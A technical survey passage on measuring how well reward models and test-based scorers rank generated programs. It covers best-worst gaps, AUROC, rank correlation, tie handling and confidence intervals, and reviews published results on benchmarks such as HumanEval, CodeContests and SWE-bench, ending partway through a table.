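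Real problem sets have lower ceilings than their average pass rate suggests, because some problems are nearly always solved and others almost never. If half the problems have a pass chance of 1 and the other half 0, the average is 0.5 but the ceiling is zero. The formula is concave in $p$, so applying it to the average pass rate can only overstate the ceiling, and counting the mixed problems directly is safer. When Ellison and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with groups of eight, only 45.8% of the groups were mixed. The formula would give the same share if every problem had a pass chance of about 7% or about 93%.

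Raw gaps from different generators are therefore not comparable. Dividing each gap by the share of mixed problems corrects for the different ceilings. Suppose a scorer has a gap of 60 points on programs from a generator with a pass chance of 0.5, and 30 points when the pass chance is 0.95. The normalised gaps are 60% and 89%, so the scorer is much closer to the limit on the second generator, despite the smaller raw gap. In the five-problem example, the normalised gap is 67%, which is also the gap on the mixed problems alone.

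*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) applies the same idea to selection accuracy. It compares ways of choosing among 32 answers only on mixed problems, because every method gets the same result on the others. But mixed problems differ greatly in difficulty. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, 472 problems were mixed, and correct answers were in the minority on 141 of them. The paper's scorer chose correctly on 38.3% of those 141. Where correct answers were in the majority, taking the most common answer was almost always right.

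Normalising the gap doesn't remove differences in difficulty between pools of programs. If seven of eight programs are correct, a scorer gets the full gap only by ranking the single wrong program last. If four are correct, it can rank any of the four correct programs first and any of the four wrong ones last. Two generators can therefore have the same share of problems with both correct and wrong programs and still give a scorer tasks of very different difficulty, so the fairest comparison of two scorers uses the same pools for both.

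### Pairwise accuracy and rank correlation

The gap uses only the highest- and lowest-scored candidates in each pool, while pairwise accuracy uses all of them. Like the reward that Jiao and colleagues used in training, pairwise accuracy is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct program scores higher, with a tie counting as half. It is usually called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compute it separately for each mixed question and average the results with equal weight.

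In the five-problem example, problem A has two correct and two incorrect programs, which make four pairs, all in the right order. Problem D has two of its four pairs in the right order, and problem E has three. The three values are 1, 0.5 and 0.75, so the average is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

For groups of two, the gap follows directly from AUROC. If a pool has $n$ candidates with no tied scores, and $c$ of them are correct, then

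$$\text{best-of-2} - \text{worst-of-2} = (2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)\,\frac{c(n-c)}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

The fraction is the share of pairs that are mixed, meaning they contain one correct and one incorrect program. For problem E the formula gives 0.5 × 4/6, or a third, as before. In larger groups the two measures can differ widely. A pool with results 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 has the maximum gap of 1, but only 7 of its 16 mixed pairs are in the right order, which is worse than chance. With results 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 1, six of the seven mixed pairs are in the right order, but the gap is zero.

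AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of correct programs accepted against the share of incorrect ones accepted as the acceptance threshold is lowered. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a single problem, best-of-N accuracy depends only on the generator's pass rate and this curve. In large groups, the start of the curve matters most, where only the highest-scored programs are accepted. By the same argument with the ranking reversed, the pass rate of the bottom-scored program depends on the end of the curve. Two scorers with the same AUROC can therefore differ in the pass rates of their top- or bottom-scored programs.

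AUROC can also mislead if the researcher pools programs from different problems before forming the pairs. Zhou and colleagues give an example of two questions with ten answers each. The first question has nine correct answers, and all ten answers score 1. The second has one correct answer, and all ten score 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, although the scores don't help choose between two answers to the same question. With ties broken at random, the expected best-worst gap is zero.

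*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) expresses this as a formula. If $\lambda$ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that come from the same problem, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

A score that measures only the difficulty of the problem has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5, but its pooled AUROC can be high.

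In practice $\lambda$ can be very small. Shum and colleagues compute AUROC over 32 attempts at each of 500 software tasks. Each task has at most 16 × 16 = 256 correct-incorrect pairs, so all 500 have at most 128,000. For the Qwen model that solved 67.0% of the tasks in a single attempt, the 16,000 attempts pooled across tasks form about 57 million such pairs. More than 99.7% of these pairs therefore compare attempts at different tasks.

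They compared two early scorers that raised the success rate by almost the same amount when choosing among attempts (4.7% and 4.5%), but whose AUROC differed by 0.095. They take the AUROC gap as evidence that one scorer was better at separating good attempts from bad. If they pooled the attempts for these two scorers as well, some of the gap may come from how well each scorer judged the difficulty of the tasks.

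Rank correlation compares the scorer's whole order with an order from the test results. Spearman's coefficient $\rho$ is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ programs without ties, where $d$ is the difference between a program's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Ficek and colleagues use this coefficient on pools of up to five programs, chosen so that each passes a different share of the tests and one passes all of them. Suppose the five programs pass 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the tests. A scorer that swaps the last two has a $\rho$ of 0.9, and so does a scorer that swaps the first two, but only the first scorer gives the user a working program.

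Ficek and colleagues also report how often a scorer ranks the best program first and how often it ranks the worst program last. The worst-last rate is stricter than the part of the best-worst gap that depends on the lowest-scored program. A scorer that ranks the 25% program last gets no credit for that problem in the worst-last rate, even though the program is incorrect and the gap is as large as it can be.

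When test results are only pass or fail, rank correlation adds little. Within a single pool without tied scores, it is a rescaled AUROC, and it may be below 1 even when the order is perfect, because all correct programs share one rank in the test results. For problem A, the order is perfect and $\rho$ is 0.89. For problems B and C, the results do not vary, so $\rho$ is undefined.

### Ties, duplicates and partial passes

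If several candidates share the highest score, the one ranked first depends on how the software breaks the tie. Sun and colleagues break ties at random. Ficek and colleagues give fractional credit, so one correct program among three tied for first earns one third of the credit. The two methods agree when averaged over many random draws, but fractional credit avoids the random variation of a single draw.

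Leaving tied programs in their original file order can inflate the gap. Many sorting routines keep tied items in their existing order, so if a file lists correct programs before incorrect ones, a scorer that gives every program the same score will appear to have the largest possible gap.

Hosseini and colleagues note that the best-of-k formula assumes no two scores are equal. Their example has ten candidates with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and results of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, where 1 means correct. In the order listed, best-of-4 is 68.1% and worst-of-4 is 21.9%, a gap of 46.2 points. But the last three candidates are tied, and the list puts the correct one ahead of the two incorrect ones. Replacing each result in a tied group with the group's average gives the exact expected value under random tie-breaking. Best-of-4 rises to 69.5%, worst-of-4 rises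 to 31.6%, and the gap shrinks to 37.9 points.

A model may write the same program many times. Scoring each copy wastes time, but deleting the copies can change the pass rate of a random pick. If five of eight samples are copies of one wrong program and the other three are different correct programs, the pass rate is 37.5%. After deletion, three of the four remaining programs are correct and the pass rate is 75%. Orlanski and colleagues put all programs into a standard format, merge exact copies, and weight each result by the number of copies, so that the best-of-k estimate still reflects what the generator produces.

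Some researchers record the share of tests a program passes instead of a pass or a failure, which can change the gap a lot. If the top-scored program passes 19 of 20 tests and the bottom-scored one passes 2, the gap is 85 percentage points by share of tests passed but zero by pass or failure, because both programs are incorrect. The ceiling also changes, since pools with no correct programs can now contribute to it. Partial credit shows whether a scorer can distinguish nearly correct programs from ones that are far from correct, which matters if somebody will repair the code. It should be reported separately, because a user who runs the program without repairing it gains nothing from the 19 passed tests if their input is one the program gets wrong.

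### How precise the gap is

If the top-scored program passes on 80% of HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{164}} = 0.031$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either way. Two scorers with pass rates of 78% and 82% could easily change places on another set of similar problems.

The gap needs its own margin of error because both pass rates come from the same problems. An easy problem tends to raise both rates and a hard one to lower both, so this shared variation partly cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. Suppose the top-scored candidates pass on 80% of 164 problems and the bottom-scored ones on 60%. Treating the two rates as independent gives a margin of 9.7 points. But if only the top-scored candidate passes on 22% of the problems and only the bottom-scored one on 2%, the variance of the per-problem difference $t_i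 - b_i$ is 0.24 − 0.20², or 0.20, and the margin is 6.8 points.

A bootstrap gives an interval for the gap without a special formula. The researcher draws 164 problems at random from the original 164, allowing repeats, keeps all the candidates for each problem drawn, and computes the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual programs instead would treat 100 candidates for each of 164 problems as 16,400 independent observations, which could make the interval up to ten times too narrow. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026), which tests whether a model can reject a list of wrong answers, resamples problems 20,000 times and keeps paired results together. To compare two scorers, a researcher computes both gaps on each resample and forms an interval from the differences.

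*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) shows how much the number of items affects the precision of a result. Its scoring method had an AUROC of 0.88 (interval 0.87 to 0.89) on a set of 10,541 answers and 0.6 (interval 0.5 to 0.7) on a set of 164. The intervals on the smaller set were about eight times wider, as expected with a 64th of the data, and too wide to rank the methods.

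Strong generators make this worse because they leave fewer mixed problems, where some samples pass and others fail, and only those can be used to evaluate the scorer. With eight samples and a pass chance of 0.95 on every problem, about 55 of the 164 HumanEval problems would be mixed. If a scorer had a normalised gap of 60% on those, with no problem where only the bottom-scored program passed, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. Sampling more programs per problem would produce more mixed problems, but it would also change the gap unless the researcher kept the group size $k$ fixed.

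## What published comparisons of top and bottom found

Three studies have examined both ends of a scorer's ranking, each with a different measure. Ficek and colleagues counted how often a scorer put the best program first and the worst one last. Zhang, Shen and colleagues measured how closely scores track correctness when only the extremes are kept. Zhu and colleagues counted the errors at each end. None published a best-worst gap, but the Ficek and Zhu studies give enough figures to narrow the range it could fall in.

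### Five programs with spread-out pass rates

To build pools of programs that clearly differ in quality, Ficek and colleagues had GPT-4o write many solutions to each problem in HumanEval Plus and MBPP Plus and ran them against the tests. They kept five solutions per problem, with pass rates spread as evenly as possible, ideally 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. No two programs in a pool have the same pass rate, and exactly one is correct. The researchers wrote 25 of the solutions by hand where the automatic search did not find suitable ones.

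The resulting collections are HE-R+, which has 164 problems and an average of 764 tests per problem, and MBPP-R+, which has 378 problems and about 108 tests per problem. Top-1 accuracy is the share of problems on which the scorer ranks the best program first, and Bottom-1 accuracy is the share on which it ranks the worst program last. A random order would score 20% on both. The scores in the lower three rows of the table come from ten generated tests per problem.

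| Scorer | HE-R+ Top-1 | HE-R+ Bottom-1 | MBPP-R+ Top-1 | MBPP-R+ Bottom-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 68.3% | 62.8% | 70.9% | 40.5% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 77.4% | 53.5% | 74.9% | 39.2% |
| Nemotron-70B reward model | 60.4% | 53.7% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Nemotron-340B reward model | 76.2% | 59.2% | 75.1% | 46.0% |
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.1% | 80.7% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| Tests by DeepSeek-R1 | 83.8% | 81.4% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
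| Tests by o3-mini | 88.2% | 84.0% | 79.9% | 80.1% |

In Top-1 accuracy, the best reward models nearly match tests written by a model of similar size. AceCodeRM-32B trails the tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by 1.7 points on HE-R+, or about three problems, and leads them by 6.4 points on MBPP-R+. In Bottom-1 accuracy, it trails them by 27 points on HE-R+ and 35 on MBPP-R+, far more than chance could explain with this many problems. The tests by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, did best on both measures. More tests also help. With 25 tests per problem instead of ten, DeepSeek-R1's Top-1 accuracy on HE-R+ rose from 83.8% to 91.6%, and its Bottom-1 accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.4%.

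These figures limit how large or small the best-worst gap can be. Each pool has one correct program, so Top-1 accuracy is also the pass rate of the top-scored programs, and the bottom-scored program passes only if the scorer ranks the correct one last. On HE-R+, AceCodeRM-32B failed to rank the correct program first on 22.6% of problems, so its bottom-scored programs pass on at most 22.6%. Its gap is therefore between 54.8 and 77.4 points, out of a possible 100. The same reasoning gives 76.4 to 88.2 points for o3-mini's tests. On MBPP-R+, AceCodeRM-32B's gap is between 49.8 and 74.9 points, so a scorer can have a large gap even with a Bottom-1 accuracy of only 39.2%.

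### Why reward models do worse at the bottom

To get Bottom-1 right, a scorer must identify which of four incorrect programs fails the most tests. A scorer that always ranked the correct program first and ordered the other four randomly would have 100% Top-1 accuracy and 25% Bottom-1 accuracy. AceCodeRM-32B's Bottom-1 accuracy on MBPP-R+ is 39.2%, only 14 points above that 25%.

This is unsurprising given how Zeng and colleagues trained AceCodeRM. Each training pair had a winner with a pass rate above 80% and a loser with a pass rate above zero but more than 40 points lower. Five programs with pass rates of 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% form ten pairs, and only two meet this rule: 100% against 50% and 100% against 25%. Neither of those is among the six pairs in which both programs are incorrect. AceCodeRM therefore had no direct training in ordering incorrect programs. The larger version is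 better than the smaller one at the top but no better at the bottom.

This can't be the whole reason, because the two Nemotron models, which are general-purpose reward models, have the same weakness. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the order of incorrect programs is partly subjective, since a program that gives wrong answers may still have merits. For example, a tidy program that sorts a list in the wrong direction might fail almost every test, while a muddled one that handles only short lists might pass half of them. A reader could reasonably prefer the tidy one because it needs only one change to work.

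Scorers that run tests have an advantage because the reference order ranks programs by the share of tests they pass. A scorer that counts passes on ten generated tests estimates that share from a smaller sample, while a reward model has to predict it from the program's text.

Which program counts as the worst also depends on the tests because, as Jiao and colleagues pointed out, a pass rate partly measures the test suite. Ficek and colleagues built a second version of the HumanEval pools, HE-R, using the original tests, which number only about ten per problem. With so few tests, they could not always find programs with five different pass rates, so these pools hold two to five programs. All four reward models had slightly higher Top-1 accuracy on HE-R than on HE-R+, but their Bottom-1 accuracy was much lower, at 16.5% to 29.3% compared with 53.5% to 62.8%. A random guess on HE-R would be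 right at least 22% of the time, and three of the four models did worse than that.

The paper does not explain why Bottom-1 dropped even though AceCodeRM-32B's rank correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.75. Both can happen if the scorer often swaps the last two programs, which lowers rank correlation only slightly but counts as a complete miss in Bottom-1. Scores from generated tests show no such drop. Because Bottom-1 can fall this far on the same 164 problems when the tests and the choice of programs change, it is a poor basis for general claims about how well reward models recognize bad code.

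Someone who only wants a working program doesn't need to care which incorrect one comes last. The order of the incorrect programs matters more to a developer who uses the scores as training rewards, because the model then also learns from differences between them.

### Bugs written on request

Many of the incorrect programs in these pools were made incorrect on purpose. Ficek and colleagues used one prompt for correct solutions and another that asked GPT-4o for a "somewhat incorrect" solution with no hint of where the mistake was. The second prompt suggested mistakes such as ignoring the last element of a list, introducing rounding errors or failing to handle negative numbers. The paper doesn't report how many of the final programs came from each prompt.

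A model's failed attempt at a problem is usually a plausible program, perhaps based on a misreading of the problem. A model asked to plant a bug starts from a correct answer and spoils one part of it. Planted bugs could be easier for a scorer to spot if they contradict something the problem plainly states, or harder if the rest of the program is flawless. The researchers also removed programs that failed completely because of crashes and similar errors. Inala and colleagues found that their scorer was better at avoiding programs that crash than at choosing correct ones, so this filter probably removed some of the easiest programs to rank last.

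Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested reward models on ordinary samples instead. They used PPE, a public collection from 2024 with 32 answers to each prompt, and examined 13 reward models on five tasks: coding (MBPP Plus), mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction following. For each model and task, they compared the top-scored eighth of the answers with the average answer. On MBPP Plus, the top eighth was correct less often than average for six of the 13 models. This did not happen for any model on the other four tasks.

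For three of the models, the top-scored program passed less often than a random pick at every group size from two upwards. With all 32 candidates, the shortfall was 17.1 percentage points for InternLM2-7B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B. Gui and colleagues report no figures for the bottom-scored programs, but the best-worst gap for these models must be negative in groups of two. The pass rates of the two programs in a pair average out to that of a random pick, so if the better-scored one passes less often than a random pick, the worse-scored one passes more often.

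Nemotron-340B appears to be the reward model that had the highest Top-1 accuracy of the four on MBPP-R+, at 75.1%. It did well on the constructed pools but not on ordinary samples for much the same problems. The constructed pools had requested bugs and evenly spread pass rates, which may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different generators, and their scoring may have differed. Ficek and colleagues added a short preamble to the prompt because it improved the reward models' accuracy. Nemotron-340B rates several qualities of an answer, and they used only its "correctness" rating. PPE predates AceCodeRM and CodeScaler, so these results don't show how scorers trained on code would do on the same samples.

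### Why keeping only the extremes raises R-squared

The second comparison comes from *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2025), in which Zhang, Shen and colleagues tried to improve a code-writing model by reinforcement learning with an unreliable scorer. They suspected that very high and very low scores were more reliable than moderate ones, so training only on responses with extreme scores would work better.

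To test this, they had a fine-tuned model write ten responses to each of the 164 HumanEval prompts and scored them with a reward model. They grouped responses with similar scores, calculated the share of correct responses in each group, and fitted a straight line that predicts this share from the score. $R^2$ compares the line's squared errors with those of a constant prediction, the average share:

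$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of the line's squared errors}}{\text{sum of the average's squared errors}}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means the line predicts every group exactly, and an $R^2$ of 0 means it does no better than predicting the average each time. The calculation was repeated for different selections of responses and for the generator at three stages of training.

| Generator | All ten | Top-scored only | Top and random | Top and bottom |
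|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.886 | 0.454 | 0.922 | 0.952 |
| Midway | 0.907 | 0.389 | 0.935 | 0.956 |
| At the end | 0.876 | 0.431 | 0.916 | 0.946 |

(Another table in the paper gives 0.841 instead of 0.922 for the top-and-random selection.)

Within each row, the scorer and its scores are the same in every column, and the changes in $R^2$ can arise purely from which responses are kept. These changes don't by themselves show that the scorer is excellent at the extremes and poor at the top alone.

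Suppose the ten responses to every problem score −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9, and the chance that a response is correct is 0.5 + 0.4 × score. The lowest-scored response is then correct 14% of the time and the highest-scored one 86% of the time. For individual responses, $R^2$ is the variance that the line explains divided by the total variance of the results:

$$R^2 = \frac{0.4^2 \times \text{variance of the scores}}{\text{variance of the results}}$$

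The results are 0 or 1 with an average of 0.5, so their variance is 0.25. The variance of all ten scores is 0.33, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.21. Keeping only the top and bottom responses raises the variance of the scores to 0.81 and $R^2$ to 0.52, although the link between score and correctness is the same (the extreme-groups effect). If only the top responses remain, every score is 0.9, so $R^2$ is zero even though these responses are correct 86% of the time. In the real data the top scores vary from problem to problem, so $R^2$ was lower than for all ten responses but above zero.

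Averaging within groups inflates $R^2$ further. If 100 responses share each score in the example, averaging them divides the random variance by 100 and raises $R^2$ for all ten scores from 0.21 to about 0.96. With only the top and bottom scores, a straight line fits the two averages exactly, so $R^2$ is 1 for any scorer whose averages differ, even by luck. The study had more than two groups, but the example shows why an $R^2$ of 0.952 for grouped responses doesn't mean that a single program's score is nearly that informative.

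The paper's own figures show a hint of this effect. Zhang and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.782 for their standard training method and 0.886 for a version that keeps several responses per prompt, although neither filters anything. They don't explain the difference, but larger groups with less random variation would produce it.

They also repeated the sampling ten times and found that the share of correct responses varied less at high scores than at moderate ones, which they took as evidence that extreme scores are more reliable. Some of this consistency would appear even if the scores were equally accurate everywhere, because observed pass rates vary less when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. In a group of 20 programs, the observed rate has a standard error of 11 points when the true rate is 50% and 5 points when it is 95%. The groups also combine responses to different problems, so a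 scorer could get a high $R^2$ partly by giving higher scores on easy problems.

The training results are better evidence that the lowest-scored responses contain useful information. A model trained on only the top-scored responses solved 75.8% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, while one trained on both the top- and bottom-scored responses solved 82.4%. On a harder set of 160 LeetCode contest problems, the figures were 16.8% and 30.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs bad examples as well as good ones. Training on the top- and bottom-scored responses beat training on all the responses by only 2.2 points on HumanEval (fewer than four problems) and 0.6 points on LeetCode (one problem). They also chose the best of five training checkpoints for each method and benchmark, which makes such small differences harder to trust. They did not publish separate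 pass rates for the top- and bottom-scored responses, so the best-worst gap of their scorer is unknown.

### CodeScaler's ranking figures

Zhu and colleagues tested their scorer, CodeScaler, on programs that Qwen3-8B-Base generated during reinforcement learning, in groups of eight per problem. They report an AUROC of 0.879 and a Cohen's $d$ of 1.71, and say the top-scored program was correct in 79.8% of the groups.

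Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The averages for correct and incorrect programs are 7.17 points apart, so a $d$ of 1.71 implies a standard deviation of about 4.2. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, $d$ also fixes the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.209) = 0.887$$

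where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The reported AUROC is within 0.01 of this. The two figures are therefore nearly the same measurement on different scales, and the large $d$ adds little evidence to the AUROC.

The paper doesn't say whether the two programs in each pair answer the same problem. If they usually don't, part of the 0.879 may come from differences in difficulty between problems. AUROC also depends on which incorrect programs are in the test set. Elsewhere the paper reports an AUROC of 0.990 for CodeScaler, but that test set contains programs written for a different problem, which are much easier to reject than programs that are almost correct.

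The 79.8% is reported without the pass rate of a random pick. Choosing the top-scored program would gain less than five points if 75% of the programs were correct, but almost 40 if 40% were. Jiao and colleagues' results also show an effect of the pool on ranking quality, which they measured with NDCG, a score that gives more credit for correct programs near the top and is 100 for a perfect order. On recent LiveCodeBench problems, the same trained judge reached 73.7 when it ranked programs from the untrained generator and 76.3 when it ranked its own, better programs.

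A direct count of errors at both ends appears in an appendix to the CodeScaler paper. Looking only at mixed groups, Zhu and colleagues found 347 in which the top-scored program failed and 166 in which the bottom-scored program passed. They don't give the number of mixed groups, $G$, but the gap on those groups must be

$$\text{gap} = \frac{G - 347}{G} - \frac{166}{G} = 1 - \frac{513}{G}$$

If the 79.8% refers to the same mixed groups, then the 347 failures are 20.2% of the groups and $G$ is about 1,718. The bottom-scored program would then pass 9.7% of the time, and the gap would be about 70 points. But if the 79.8% also covers groups in which every program passed or every program failed, $G$ could be quite different. With 1,000 mixed groups, for example, the gap would be 49 points.

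CodeScaler put an incorrect program first about twice as often as it put a correct one last. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that reward models are weaker at the bottom, because the two studies count errors differently. Putting the wrong one of several incorrect programs last is an error in Bottom-1 accuracy but not in the CodeScaler count. The two-to-one ratio may also come from the share of correct programs in the mixed groups. If about a third were correct, random scores would produce about the same ratio.

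The check also used the same generator and problem collection that supplied CodeScaler's training pairs, and Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they kept the checked programs out of training. The figures could therefore be too high for new problems or programs from another model. They did test the top choice on programs from two other model families, using 239 of the easier CodeContests problems. With eight candidates from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the top-scored program passed 25.1% of the time, compared with 18.4% for a single attempt. With candidates from Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 21.8% and 15.9%. CodeScaler's ranking is therefore also useful for programs from other models, but these tests include no results for the bottom-scored programs.

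## How often the top-scored program fails

When CodeScaler chose among eight programs by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, its top choice failed on 74.9% of the problems. Some of these failures were selection errors, where the pool did hold a correct program, and on the other problems all eight programs were wrong. The failure rate is the sum of these two parts:

$$1 - \text{best-of-}k = (1 - \text{pass@}k) + (\text{pass@}k - \text{best-of-}k)$$

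The first bracket is the share of problems with no correct candidate among the $k$, and the second is the selection error. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) make the same division in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* and point out that the remedies differ. A better scorer can reduce selection error, but when every candidate is wrong, the candidates have to change.

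Measuring the overall failure rate requires testing only the top-scored program for each problem. The split requires testing every candidate, and many papers don't report it.

### A 7-billion-parameter generator and a small scorer

Orlanski and colleagues published enough figures to calculate both parts. They sampled 128 programs per problem from Qwen 2.5 Coder Instruct 7B at a temperature of 1.0, ranked them with a 1.5-billion-parameter outcome reward model, and computed best-of-64 accuracy. They trained the scorer on up to six pairs of correct and incorrect programs per problem, all generated by the same 7B model. About 4,700 of the training problems came from CodeContests and 7,300 from GSM8K, where the model wrote a short program to compute each answer. The training data did not include HumanEval or MBPP, so results on those benchmarks show how well the scorer works on unfamiliar kinds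 of problems. The researchers trained the scorer six times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

The candidates were also ranked by the number of reference tests they passed. This ranking puts a correct program first whenever the group contains one, so it fails only when no candidate is correct. Subtracting this ranking's failure rate from the scorer's gives the selection error.

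| Problems | Top choice fails | No correct candidate | Selection error | Majority vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 93.7% | 79.3% | 14.4% | 97.5% |
| HumanEval | 18.6% | 4.0% | 14.6% | 15.8% |
| MBPP | 30.3% | 10.0% | 20.3% | 33.6% |

When a group contained a correct program, the scorer ranked an incorrect one first far more often on CodeContests (69%) than on HumanEval (15%). The selection error, which counts these failures as a share of all groups, is still almost the same on both benchmarks because only 20.7% of CodeContests groups contained a correct program, compared with 96% on HumanEval.

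The last column shows majority voting, which returns the program that the generator wrote most often, ignoring differences in layout. It needs no training and almost no computation, yet on HumanEval it was right on 84.2% of problems, compared with 81.4% for the scorer, a difference of about five problems out of 164. This difference is larger than the variation between training seeds, but another set of similar problems could reverse it. On MBPP the scorer led by 3.3 points, while a smaller scorer with 500 million parameters did no better than majority voting.

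Majority voting did badly on CodeContests because the 128 samples for each problem included about 127 different programs on average, so the vote was close to a random pick. HumanEval functions are shorter, and the 128 samples included only about 101 different programs. The programs that the model repeated were usually correct.

The paper gives no pass rate for a random pick, but about 77% of the distinct HumanEval programs were correct. The rate for all samples is probably higher, because samples for easy problems are often identical, so those problems contribute fewer distinct programs. If so, the scorer's top pick beat a random pick by less than five percentage points on HumanEval.

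A single test removed more selection error than the scorer did. When Orlanski and colleagues discarded the CodeContests programs that failed the first test and applied majority voting to the rest, 15.7% of the top choices were correct. Replacing the vote with the scorer raised this to 16.9%, and filtering with ten tests before scoring left a selection error of 2.6%. On HumanEval, majority voting still beat the scorer after filtering with ten tests (92.5% against 90.1%). These tests came from the reference tests used to judge correctness, so they could hardly reject a program counted as correct, whereas a user's own tests might.

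Selection error can also rise when the generator improves. On CodeContests, the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer had a selection error of 1.6% with the smallest generator (500 million parameters) and 19.1% with the largest (14 billion). The error rose because the larger generator produced many more correct programs, even though the scorer missed a smaller share of them (60% instead of 72%). The top choice still failed less often with the larger generator, 87.1% of the time instead of 99.4%.

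### Three different "false positive" rates

A paper that reports a "false positive rate" for a scorer may mean any of three quantities:

- the share of wrong programs that the scorer accepts, which is the usual meaning in statistics;
- the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which statisticians call the false discovery rate;
- the share of problems on which the top-scored program fails.

The share of acceptances that are wrong depends on how many candidates were correct to begin with. If a share $p$ of the candidates is correct, and the scorer accepts a share $t$ of the correct programs and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, then

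$$\text{wrong share of accepted programs} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + tp}$$

A scorer might accept 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 candidates are correct, it would accept 45 correct programs and 95 wrong ones, so 68% of the accepted programs would be wrong. If 500 are correct, it would accept 450 correct and 50 wrong, so only 10% would be wrong.

| Correct candidates | Wrong share of accepted programs |
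|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

When 5% of the candidates are correct, the scorer would have to accept only one in 190 wrong programs to keep the wrong share of its acceptances to 10%. A scorer that seems reliable on easy problems can therefore be nearly useless as a filter on hard ones, even if it accepts the same share of correct programs and the same share of wrong programs on both.

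Orlanski and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 60.1% when ten tests filter CodeContests programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. This must be the share of accepted programs that are wrong, rather than the term's usual meaning, the share of wrong programs that are accepted, because they also report that ten tests remove 90% to 97% of the candidates on that collection. The rate was 51.2% for programs from a 3-billion-parameter generator, which was right more often.

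The acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs don't determine how often the top choice fails, because that depends only on which program scores highest. If a scorer accepts 9 correct programs and 19 wrong ones for every problem, its top choice could fail on every problem or on none. If it ranks the accepted programs in random order, the top choice fails 68% of the time.

### Stronger generators on contest problems

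Most published figures come from small open generators. In *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking*, Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh (2025) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter scorer to choose among ten programs from a generator of the same size. They tested it on MultiPL-E, a translation of Python problems into other programming languages. Across eight languages, the top choice of their best version failed 29.1% of the time, compared with 33.9% for a single program from DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, a model of the same size. The top choice's failure rate ranged from 18.3% in Python to 60.4% in Bash, a language for Linux command scripts. The paper doesn't report how often at least one of the ten programs was correct, so it is unclear whether the scorer caused most of the Bash failures.

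Ma and colleagues trained a model to search for inputs on which candidate programs disagree. In one set of contest experiments, they used a much larger generator, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, with 64 candidates per problem. The table shows how often the chosen program failed on five collections of contest problems when it was chosen at random, by a general-purpose Skywork reward model, or by a vote among the programs on the trained model's inputs.

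| Problems | Random pick | Reward model | Voting on inputs | Reward model's selection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 24.6% | 26.4% | 15.9% | at least 10.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.3% | 25.1% | 17.1% | at least 8.0% |
| OJBench | 62.9% | 65.1% | 51.4% | at least 13.7% |
| ICPC-Eval | 76.4% | 78.0% | 68.8% | at least 9.2% |
| CodeForces | 60.3% | 65.6% | 49.1% | at least 16.5% |

The paper doesn't report pass@64, but the voting results set a lower limit on the selection error in the last column. On USACO, voting found a correct program for 84.1% of the problems, so at least that share of the pools contained one. The reward model chose a correct program for 73.6%, so its selection error was at least 10.5%.

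With this stronger generator, the reward model did worse than a random pick on four of the five collections. The results show that a better generator doesn't make a general-purpose reward model useful for scoring contest programs. A scorer trained on code, such as CodeScaler, might do better.

### Patches for real software projects

On SWE-bench Verified, where each candidate is a patch, the scorer often reads the whole record of how a coding agent produced it. Shum and colleagues compared their scorer, SWE-RM, with several earlier ones on the same pools of 32 attempts per task. The SWE-Gym scorer is a 32-billion-parameter model that reads an attempt and scores it. DeepSWE has one scorer that reads attempts and another that runs generated tests, both developed from the earlier R2E-Gym system. Agentless also runs generated tests. The table gives the share of tasks on which the top-scored patch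 failed, for two Qwen3-Coder models.

| Scorer | Flash | Max |
|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 48.8% | 34.6% |
| Agentless, generated tests | 47.4% | 35.0% |
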